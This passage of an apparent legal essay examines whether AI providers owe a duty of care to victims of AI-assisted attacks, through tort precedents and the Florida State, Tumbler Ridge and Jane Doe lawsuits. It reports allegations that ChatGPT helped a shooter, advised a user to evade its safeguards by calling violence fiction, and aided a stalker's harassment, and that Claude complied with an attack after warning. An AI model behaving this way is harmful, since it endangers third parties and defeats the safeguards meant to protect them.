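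That reasoning may not protect an agent provider. An agent reduces the skill an attack requires, so its provider can hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable because it was difficult.

The owner of the World Trade Center brought a similar claim after terrorists set off a fertilizer bomb beneath it in 1993. It argued that the manufacturers could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), another federal appeals court found no duty. The fertilizer was safe as sold, and the bombers had altered it by mixing it with other chemicals. The court did not accept that earlier fertilizer bombings, including one at the University of Wisconsin in 1970, should have led the manufacturers to expect this one.

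In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court ruled that gun makers owed no duty to the victims of handgun shootings in the case, even though the makers could not plausibly say that shootings were unforeseeable. Relatives of people killed, along with one survivor, had accused the manufacturers of distributing guns so carelessly that many reached criminals. A jury had held three manufacturers partly liable for the survivor's injuries, although police had never found the gun. The court reasoned that a duty to control others depends on a relationship that puts the defendant in the best position to protect against the harm. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to shops, and the guns then passed through unknown hands before a shooting. The court also worried about the enormous number of possible plaintiffs and defendants. It left open whether better evidence about particular distributors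 might change the result.

Victims did win a ruling on duty after the attacks of September 11, 2001. People injured on the ground, and the families of those killed there, sued the airlines for letting the hijackers through security. Some also sued Boeing, alleging that its cockpit doors were too weak. The defendants argued that nobody could have foreseen hijackers flying airliners into buildings. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal court in Manhattan, refused to dismiss the claims. He reasoned that airlines screened passengers to stop hijackers, and that a crash that kills people on the ground is one of the dangers of a hijacking, even if nobody predicted this particular plan. He distinguished *Hamilton* because the airlines controlled who and what came aboard. Nearly all the plaintiffs later settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines or Boeing had been careless.

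| Defendant | Dealt directly with the attacker | Had a means of stopping the attack as it happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer makers | No | No | Claims dismissed |
| Gun makers | No | No | No duty |
| Airlines | Yes, at the airport | Yes, by screening passengers | Duty |
| Boeing | No | Yes, through the cockpit door | Duty |
| Provider of a hosted agent | Usually, through an account | Yes, by refusing or cutting off access | Undecided |

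In these cases, the defendants who owed a duty were responsible for a safeguard between the attacker and the victims that was meant to stop this kind of wrongdoer. Foreseeability does not explain the results, because gun makers had far more reason to expect a shooting than Boeing had to expect September 11. A provider that advertises filters against cyberattacks is in a similar position to the defendants who owed a duty. But on this reasoning, companies without safeguards might seem to owe less than companies with poor ones, and judges would have to prevent that result. Hellerstein could point to federal aviation rules that required airlines to screen passengers.

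The September 11 ruling also helps AI victims less because Congress had capped the airlines' liability soon after the attacks, so the judge had less reason to fear that a duty would ruin them. No such cap protects AI providers, and an agent can attack many victims at once. The ShinyHunters break-in at a single software company affected about 200 of its customers. A New York judge could accept all the points above about control and still follow *Hamilton* because so many victims could sue.

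### The Florida State University shooting

A Florida court may be the first to decide this question, in a case where the AI system gave information but took no action. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty, PBS reports. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026.

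In her *Complaint* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. He discussed earlier school shootings, his loneliness and his interest in Nazism. ChatGPT identified guns in photographs he uploaded and explained how they worked. When he asked how many deaths would bring a school shooting national attention, it told him that three or more was usually enough. It also told him that the student union was busiest on weekdays between 11:30 and 1:30. The shooting began at about 11:57. Joshi says that he also asked that day what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter. She says that ChatGPT answered and that no safeguard passed the conversation to a human reviewer.

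Joshi argues that OpenAI owed a duty to its users and to "any other foreseeable persons", including bystanders. She also argues that it voluntarily took on a duty to the public, because its founding documents commit it to developing AI for the benefit of all humanity. The second argument looks weak. Courts usually find that a defendant has taken on a duty because he began a specific protective task and did it badly, or because somebody relied on him to do it. A mission statement is much vaguer, and Chabba did not go to the campus in reliance on it. Other victims have also sued, including Elizabeth Mall, who alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that ChatGPT should have refused Ikner's requests and that OpenAI should have flagged or reported him.

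OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were publicly available, according to Fortune (2026). Its motion to dismiss argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (summarized in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it similarly denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Published coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling on the motion in her case.

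Under Florida law, OpenAI could owe a duty of care even if it could not have known the plan. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a trenching machine struck an underground cable in an area that the power company had marked as safe. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises when the defendant's conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk", which concerns the general danger. Whether the defendant could foresee the particular injury is a question of proximate cause, which the jury usually decides. So to establish a duty, Joshi needs to show that a chatbot that discusses weapons and crowded places with anyone creates a foreseeable danger to others, not that OpenAI knew about Ikner.

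Another federal judge in Florida has applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother alleged that a role-playing chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. As the policy group Fathom explains, the court let her negligence claim proceed because the developers allegedly knew of the risks and created a foreseeable danger by releasing the product. But her son was the user, and nobody committed a crime between the chatbot's answers and his death.

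OpenAI's argument about warning is more serious, because OpenAI describes the case as a failure to control somebody else. Joshi can answer that ChatGPT also helped the gunman. How much it helped is debatable. Anyone could learn when the student union was busy by walking past it at lunchtime, and a gun's manual explains how to load it. Unlike the campus website and the gun's maker, OpenAI had all of Ikner's questions in one place. That is a good reason to say that it should have recognized the danger, but a weaker reason to say that its answers created it.

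Florida appeals courts also recognize a duty to guard against another person's wrongdoing when the defendant controls the wrongdoer, the place or the instrument of harm. Joshi alleges that OpenAI "retains control" of ChatGPT while people use it, but the instrument that killed her husband was a gun. In the clinic's case, the instrument was the agent, and the provider could have switched it off. A ruling for OpenAI in the Florida State case would therefore leave open whether a provider owes a duty in a directed attack.

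### A duty for every dangerous agent?

Cecil Abungu, a legal researcher, wants to make these disputes less dependent on the details of each case. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) worries that developers will escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly how an agent caused harm. He argues that developers chose to make their systems hard to predict. They accept opaque models in return for better performance, and give up direct control so that agents can work alone. He calls these *abstraction choices*, and thinks it would be unfair to let a developer benefit from unpredictability it had designed.

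Abungu proposes that in states where duty depends heavily on foreseeability, courts should judge foreseeability by broad categories of risk. A judge would treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (pursuing aims that nobody intended), malfunction or misuse. The plaintiff would not have to show that the developer could foresee the particular chain of events. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injuries caused by agents that work with little or no human oversight.

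The argument from abstraction choices works better for malfunctions than for misuse. When an agent controlling a stove starts a fire nobody wanted, the developer's decision to give up control helps explain the fire. When an agent attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions, its opacity has little to do with the harm, because the agent did what its user asked. A categorical rule for misuse therefore needs a different justification. Providers' knowledge of past attacks and their ability to intervene would probably justify one, and neither depends on how opaque the model is.

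Critics can also object that the same rule would expose the makers of every general tool to liability, since misuse of cars, phones and kitchen knives is just as foreseeable as a category. Abungu can reply that a duty is only the first element of negligence, and that a knife maker who took reasonable care would still win. But a company that loses on duty has to disclose documents and prepare for trial, and many will settle to avoid that. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment. A careful company might therefore pay because a judge found a duty, even though no jury found it careless.

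Abungu's limits answer part of this objection, since knives and phones do not carry out tasks on their own. But the limits also exclude many likely victims. The clinic could not use the rule unless the attack hurt a patient, and an agent whose operator approves every important step might not count as autonomous enough. A category based on control would fit misuse better. It could cover companies that run an agent on their own systems while a user attacks someone with it, but not the makers of text editors or of models that people run on their own computers. Like Abungu's rule, it would let the jury decide whether the company took reasonable care.

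### England and Canada

English judges also distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, escaped at night from an island camp while the officers in charge slept. They took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the government could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty because the officers had control of the boys and should have expected them to use the nearby boats to get away.

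The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow. Vandals set fire to an empty cinema, and the fire damaged neighboring buildings. The cinema's owner had not known about earlier attempts to start fires there, and the Lords held that it was not liable. Lord Goff said that people generally have no duty to stop others from causing damage, except when they create a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. His example was a man who stores fireworks in an unlocked shed, where boys find them and burn down the house next door. A victim's lawyer would compare a poorly guarded agent to the fireworks. The provider would compare it to the cinema, a useful building that was not especially dangerous until vandals set fire to it. English courts also make an exception for defendants who have a special level of control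 over the source of danger, which probably applies to a provider that can suspend the attacker's account.

Canadian courts recognize a duty of care when the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the parties' relationship was close enough, unless wider policy reasons weigh against it. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), two drunk teenagers stole an unlocked car from a garage in a small Ontario town, and one suffered a severe brain injury when the other crashed it. The Supreme Court of Canada held, with two judges dissenting, that the garage owed the injured boy no duty. Theft of an unlocked car with its keys inside was foreseeable, but the majority found too little evidence that the garage should have foreseen a thief driving it dangerously and injuring someone.

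The Canadian court required evidence that both the theft and the dangerous driving that followed were foreseeable, so a victim of an AI-assisted attack would need to show that the provider should have expected the kind of injury she suffered, not just that criminals misuse software. Published reports of extortion with agents would help a clinic that had paid a ransom. The family of a patient who died because an attack had shut down a hospital's equipment would also need evidence that misuse of agents could foreseeably cause physical injury.

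## Known dangerous users and the duty to warn

A company with no duty to the public at large may owe a duty to one person once it learns that a particular user means to harm her. Knowledge alone usually doesn't create this duty, but courts impose it on people who also have a special relationship with the dangerous person or who give him something dangerous to use. A company that runs an AI agent is similar to both groups but doesn't fit exactly into either.

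### What the therapists owed Tatiana Tarasoff

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told the clinicians treating him that he intended to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that the clinicians decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The officers found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months after revealing his plan.

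Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty arose from the therapists' special relationship with Poddar. The court dismissed the claim against the campus police, who also knew about the threat, because they had no such relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

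Four years later the same court limited the duty to warn to identifiable victims. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender who had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. Within a day he killed a boy who lived nearby. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any particular child.

California wrote the therapists' duty into statute in 1985. The duty applies when a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognize no such duty.

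### A provider that treats nobody

A provider that reads flagged conversations knows some of what a therapist would know about a user. But selling a subscription does not create any of the special relationships that courts already recognize, so a victim has to ask a court to recognize a new one. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, is asking a California court to do so, arguing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the killer. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

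California's statute doesn't settle whether OpenAI has a duty to warn. It protects licensed therapists from liability except in the circumstances it describes. A company outside the statute doesn't get that protection, and whether it owes a duty depends on the reasoning in *Tarasoff*, a court decision that predates the statute. The better argument for OpenAI is that a therapist meets the patient, is trained to assess him and can start the process of having him confined, while a provider can do little except close the account and tell somebody. Closing the account stops an attack by a hosted agent, at least until the attacker finds another one, but it doesn't stop a user from shooting someone.

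A provider also has more trouble judging how serious a threat is than a therapist does. A therapist "should determine" that a patient is dangerous if a competent colleague would have, but content reviewers have no settled professional standard. Lior points out that even trained therapists struggle to show that they can predict violence. This is a good reason not to hold a provider liable for misreading an ambiguous conversation, but a poor excuse when its own reviewers have read the conversation and concluded that the user is dangerous.

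Whether the victim is identifiable depends on the kind of attack. People who talk to a chatbot about violence often name nobody, so they resemble the offender in *Thompson* more than Poddar. An agent that breaks into a network has to specify a target in its commands, so the provider's logs would contain the hacked clinic's internet address, and often its name. But *Tarasoff* concerns violence, so a clinic that lost only money and records would need a court to extend the duty to a new kind of harm as well as a new kind of defendant.

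### Is an account like a lent car?

Under the rule of *negligent entrustment*, someone who supplies an object to a person he knows or has reason to know is likely to use it dangerously can be liable for the physical harm that results (*Restatement (Second) of Torts*, 1965, section 390). The rule doesn't require a special relationship or a named victim. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court applied the rule to a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk customer, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend. When Congress restricted most other suits against gun sellers, it kept an exception for negligent entrustment.

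Section 390 requires the supplier to know something about the particular recipient, so it rarely applies to manufacturers. It suits a provider that has been warned about one user, but one difficulty is that it covers *chattels*, meaning movable objects, while an account gives access to software on somebody else's computers. Section 308 may fit better, because it covers people who let someone dangerous use a thing they control, and a hosted agent remains under the provider's control.

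The case for liability can be stronger against a provider that keeps a dangerous user's account open than against someone who lends a car to a dangerous driver. If the car's owner learns an hour after handing over the keys that his friend is drunk, he may have no way to get the car back. A provider supplies its model again with every request and can stop at any moment, so it can't claim that a warning came too late if the user was still using the model when the warning arrived.

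Unlike a car owner, who usually sees the borrower, a provider opens millions of accounts automatically and first learns that a user may be dangerous from a flag or a complaint. Under the Restatement, a person has "reason to know" a fact if he has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, but he does not have to look for more. Courts would have to decide whether a company "has" the information in a flag that no employee has opened. The clinic would say it does, because the company built the filter to collect that information.

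The entrusted thing must also cause the harm, as the agent did in the clinic's case. After a shooting, the victims have to show that the chatbot, and not only the gun, contributed to the harm.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI admits that before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, it banned the ChatGPT account of a local teenager who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. It banned the account, which belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025 and did not tell the police.

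The two sides dispute part of what happened inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended going to law enforcement, but leadership overruled them. The plaintiffs allege that two reviewers considered her a credible threat. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting police, which Lior describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the decision not to contact police, and that the company was protecting its reputation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

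After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed to act on this account too. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes two *Mother Jones* articles, one based on unnamed sources. The articles report that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

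OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to Bot Mutiny, it told the court that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It added that she disliked newer versions, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. The refusals help OpenAI show that its safeguards often worked, but they complicate its argument about what it knew, because they gave the company many chances to notice her. A refusal does not necessarily alert an employee, so the plaintiffs would still have to show what the staff knew.

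On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter to the town saying that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". By apologizing, he conceded that alerting the police would have been better, but not that the law required it.

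Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that families and survivors filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco that month. They accused OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers, students and a principal, sued in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on September 21. It alleged that company leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. With a suit by the local school district, the total reached 41. Some plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the killer.

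OpenAI's motions in September relied on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case that another country's courts are much better placed to hear. They did not ask the court to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty. OpenAI argued that the shooting involved British Columbia's police, schools, mental-health services and gun laws (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also said that many witnesses were in Canada, where a California court could not compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

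The plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. Each side is partly right, because the evidence about what OpenAI knew is mostly in California, while the evidence about what the police could have done with a warning is in Canada.

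On November 18 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on other grounds, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs entirely secret. She allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons, and ordered the release of other documents on December 8. News coverage up to early December reports no ruling on the duty to warn or on whether the cases belong in Canada. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

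If the plaintiffs can prove what they say about the reviewers, they have strong evidence that OpenAI recognized a serious threat. Their evidence that OpenAI could have identified the victims is weaker. Reports of the June 2025 conversations describe gun violence in general, and under *Thompson* a threat against no particular person creates no duty to warn potential victims. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI didn't need a victim's name to call the police, because the police could have visited the user, whose name OpenAI had or could find out.

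### What OpenAI changed

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that over the past several months it had changed its protocol for referring violent users to law enforcement. The Logic reports that OpenAI said it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new protocol. Global News asked repeatedly when the changes had taken effect and got no answer. If OpenAI adopted the stricter rule before the shooting, that would raise the question of why nobody applied it to that account.

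According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April, the company investigates further when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

The plaintiffs can't use the new protocol to prove that the old one was careless. US federal courts exclude evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, so that companies won't put off making them. But requiring "imminent" danger is open to criticism even as a rule for the future. Poddar killed Tarasoff two months after he announced his intention, and Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after her ban. A company that waits for imminent danger could stay silent in both cases. The *Tarasoff*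 court required a serious danger and did not say that it had to be imminent.

### Jane Doe and the restored account

In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed in San Francisco in April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe describes a former boyfriend who believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this delusion and then helped him harass her by writing dozens of clinical-looking reports about her. One gave her a "Final Integrity Score" of 26 percent and him 96. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts. Doe has not seen his chat logs, and relies mainly on the reports and on emails he copied to her.

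On August 28, 2025, according to Doe, OpenAI closed the user's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day. The next day, after what Doe says was a review by a member of the safety team, OpenAI restored the account and told him it had closed it by mistake. He then emailed OpenAI a link to a report that gave Doe's full name. She says the company treated his messages as a routine problem with access to his subscription.

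Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on November 13. She named the man, called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", explained what he was doing with ChatGPT and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and under review, but she heard nothing more. In the following weeks, the man left her threatening voicemails, including one about whether she would walk away "with your legs intact", and used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she was dead.

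Police arrested him in January on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency order, explains that the criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. In April the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him from jail. Doe sued the next day.

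On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6, and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. OpenAI had already suspended the account on April 8, the day it said it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless by "the situation" OpenAI meant the man's release. The order doesn't establish that OpenAI owed Doe a duty of care. Keeping the account suspended for three more weeks was a very small burden on the company, so a judge could order it without settling a new question of tort law. But the chat logs gave Doe a record of the system's replies to the man, and most victims have no such evidence.

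Doe pleads negligent entrustment as well as ordinary negligence. Restoring a banned account closely resembles returning the keys to a driver one has just stopped. OpenAI can reply that the ban concerned weapons, not stalking, and may have been a mistake. A man who wrote obsessively about suffocation could plausibly trigger a weapons filter without planning a massacre. Doe's own letter is better evidence than the August flag because it described the danger she actually faced. Section 390 may still be a problem for her because it covers physical harm, and she mostly alleges distress and damage to her reputation.

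### Why a named victim who has complained has the best claim

A victim like Doe is identifiable because she has identified herself. Doe also gave OpenAI her stalker's name and email address, so it could have read his account and compared it with her letter, without searching millions of conversations to find him. He was sending her the reports himself, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether to disclose his secrets to her. A duty in such a case would therefore place only a small burden on the provider.

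A complaint also makes it harder for OpenAI to plead ignorance. OpenAI can say that its filters missed something or that a conversation was ambiguous, but it can't say that about a letter it answered. Its answer might also create a separate duty, since courts sometimes hold a defendant to a specific promise of help if the victim relied on it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and Yahoo promised to remove them but did not do so for about two months. A federal appeals court let her sue over the promise, although websites' legal immunity blocked her negligence claim. Doe would have to show that OpenAI's reply was definite enough to count as a promise and that she relied on it, for instance by not seeking help elsewhere.

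Some complaints will be false, and a stalker might report his victim to have her account closed. The provider therefore has reason to investigate before it bans anyone permanently, and perhaps to restrict the account in the meantime, but not to ignore the complaint.

The clinic could also become a complainant. If it discovered the break-in while the agent was still working, it could send the provider its own internet address and the time of the attack, and the provider could check its logs within minutes. Under a rule that protects people who complain, the provider would have to act even if it had no general duty to look for attacks. But this helps only victims who know which company to contact.

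### A hundred thousand false alarms

Most future victims never write to the provider, so a broader duty to warn would have to rely on automated detection, which performs badly when the behavior it is meant to detect is very rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. A detector that catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 people who are not planning violence.

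- Real planners flagged: 99% × 100 = 99
- Innocent users flagged: 0.1% × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000
- Chance that a flagged user is planning violence: 99 ÷ 100,099 ≈ 0.1%

A company that sent every flag to the police would report about a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one. Innocent users outnumber people planning attacks by a million to one, so even a detector with a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

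Having people read the flags is much more practical. At the $20 per review assumed earlier for the clinic's provider, reading all of them would cost about $2 million, or $20,000 for each planner the detector caught. If the reviewers recognized 90 percent of those planners and wrongly suspected 1 percent of the innocent users, they would suspect 89 planners and about 1,000 innocent people, so about one suspect in twelve would be dangerous. The base rate is therefore a strong reason not to report flagged users automatically, but only a weak reason not to have people read the flags.

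Canada's government asked for something close to the second of these. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess whether the federal police should see each message it had flagged in the past year.

A provider that receives a complaint starts with much better odds of finding a dangerous user. If 30 percent of people who report a stalker by name are right (another invented figure), the accused user has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous before anybody opens his account. The provider also has more evidence when an agent is caught breaking into a network than it would have from a conversation, because it can see the user's acts as well as his words. The typical false alarm in these cases is a security tester who has permission and can usually prove it.

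### When to tell the police

A mistaken report can send police to the home of a novelist or a person with intrusive violent thoughts, and an armed visit can endanger someone in a mental health crisis. Users who expect their conversations to reach the police may stop confiding in a chatbot, including some it would have encouraged to get help. The law professor Eric Goldman told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public, that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. Lior adds that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance and give governments access to sensitive information about millions of users. *Tarasoff* never raised this problem on the same scale because therapists see far fewer people.

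But Lior also thinks privacy is a weaker objection for AI companies than it was for therapists, who owe their patients strict confidentiality. Providers already scan conversations for misuse, so a duty limited to what their systems have flagged would not require them to read much more. It is unsettled how strictly US law protects these conversations. The Stored Communications Act restricts what some communications services may disclose, but lets them tell US authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

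A simple calculation helps to set a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the user is dangerous, *B* the expected benefit of reporting someone who is, and *C* the harm of reporting someone who isn't. Reporting does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *B* is 20 times *C*, the company should report whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. In the example, *p* is 0.1 percent for the raw flags, far below this threshold, and 8 percent for the cases that remained after human review, which is above it. The ratio is debatable. Preventing a massacre is worth far more than avoiding twenty unnecessary police visits, but *B* has to be discounted because the police can't prevent every attack they hear about.

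The same calculation gives lower thresholds for milder steps. Reading a flagged conversation does little harm to an innocent user, so it makes sense even when the user is unlikely to be dangerous. Pausing an agent that appears to be attacking a network delays an honest tester and makes him explain his work, so moderate suspicion is enough to justify it. Before a provider sends a person's private conversations to the police, a human should have to judge that he poses a serious danger, though not necessarily that he will act this week. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that he wants laws requiring such referrals. A statute could at least set the threshold in advance, whereas a jury would apply one after an attack, knowing that the user had turned out to be dangerous.

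## What the victim must prove: careless conduct, causation and a loss that counts

A victim who persuades a judge that the provider owed her a duty still has to prove that the provider was careless, that its carelessness caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In a civil case, she must show that each of these is more likely true than not. Carelessness may be the easiest to prove if the provider ignored a warning. But her claim fails if she can't prove the other two, however badly the provider behaved.

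### How much care is enough

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

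*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

The formula works best for one precaution at a time, where *P* × *L* is the loss that precaution would avoid. Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals using a provider's agent cause expected losses of $40 million a year.

- A monitoring system costs $10 million and halves the losses, which saves $20 million. The provider has to install it.
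- A further measure costs $15 million and saves only $2 million more. The provider can leave it out.

Together the two measures cost $25 million and save $22 million, so a provider that assessed them as a package could argue that it needed neither. Courts should therefore assess each one separately.

The burden also includes costs to other people. A system that stops break-ins will also refuse some security testers who have permission to attack the networks they are testing. If the refused work is worth $12 million, the burden of the monitoring system rises to $22 million, more than the $20 million it saves. But the victim can then propose a better-targeted version that verifies testers' identities. If verification costs another $1 million and reduces the value of refused work to $3 million, the burden falls to $14 million and the provider has to take the precaution. Much of a trial about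 breach would probably concern whether such an alternative was available at the time.

Ramakrishnan thinks this attention to outside benefits is a major advantage of negligence. If a user asks for code that could help either a defender or an attacker, a company that must pay for every misuse has a reason to refuse, even if most people who ask are defenders. It has less reason to refuse if it must pay only when it acted unreasonably.

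Jurors rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and they may dislike a company that puts a price on injuries. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later cut to $3.5 million, after hearing that Ford had put off cheap improvements to the Pinto's fuel tank to save money. Jurors might react similarly to a provider with a spreadsheet showing that attacks on clinics cost less than paying reviewers, even if the arithmetic was right.

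### Judging the developers or the model

In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi argues that courts should examine what people at AI companies did, and objects that much AI law focuses on the technology instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, bases how closely a model is regulated on the computing power used to train it, and product liability depends on whether a product has unsafe features. Choi thinks this focus lets engineers distance themselves from the harm their work does. In a negligence case, the court judges whether they were careful when they designed, tested, released and maintained the system.

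This approach suits cases of misuse, because a backlog of unread warnings may be evidence of wrongdoing even though an agent's skill at finding software flaws is not. Choi adds that the standard is objective. A court would expect any developer, expert or hobbyist, to know the techniques in common use, but not to have adopted cutting-edge research.

Choi also considers the more lenient standard for doctors and lawyers, whose conduct courts compare with the established customs of their profession. He says this may fit AI better, since practices change quickly and experts disagree about them. Experts would still have to explain in court what the custom was, and practices that nobody defends would still count as careless. But the standard would protect strangers poorly. Only a few companies make the most capable agents, and if they all left flags unread over the weekend, that would be the custom.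 The clinic also had no dealings with the provider, unlike a patient, who chooses a doctor and can ask about the treatment.

The model's behavior can still be evidence of whether its developers were careful. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. Ramakrishnan would go further and let the jury infer carelessness without more proof if a model does something closely analogous to a serious crime or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. In the Mexican breach, where Claude reportedly warned the user and then complied, a jury could reasonably infer that a safeguard had failed. The inference is weaker when an attacker has disguised a break-in as an authorized test, because even a carefully built agent can be deceived.

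### Custom, safety frameworks and statutes

In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges to New York met a storm off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. At the time, most tug owners did not supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

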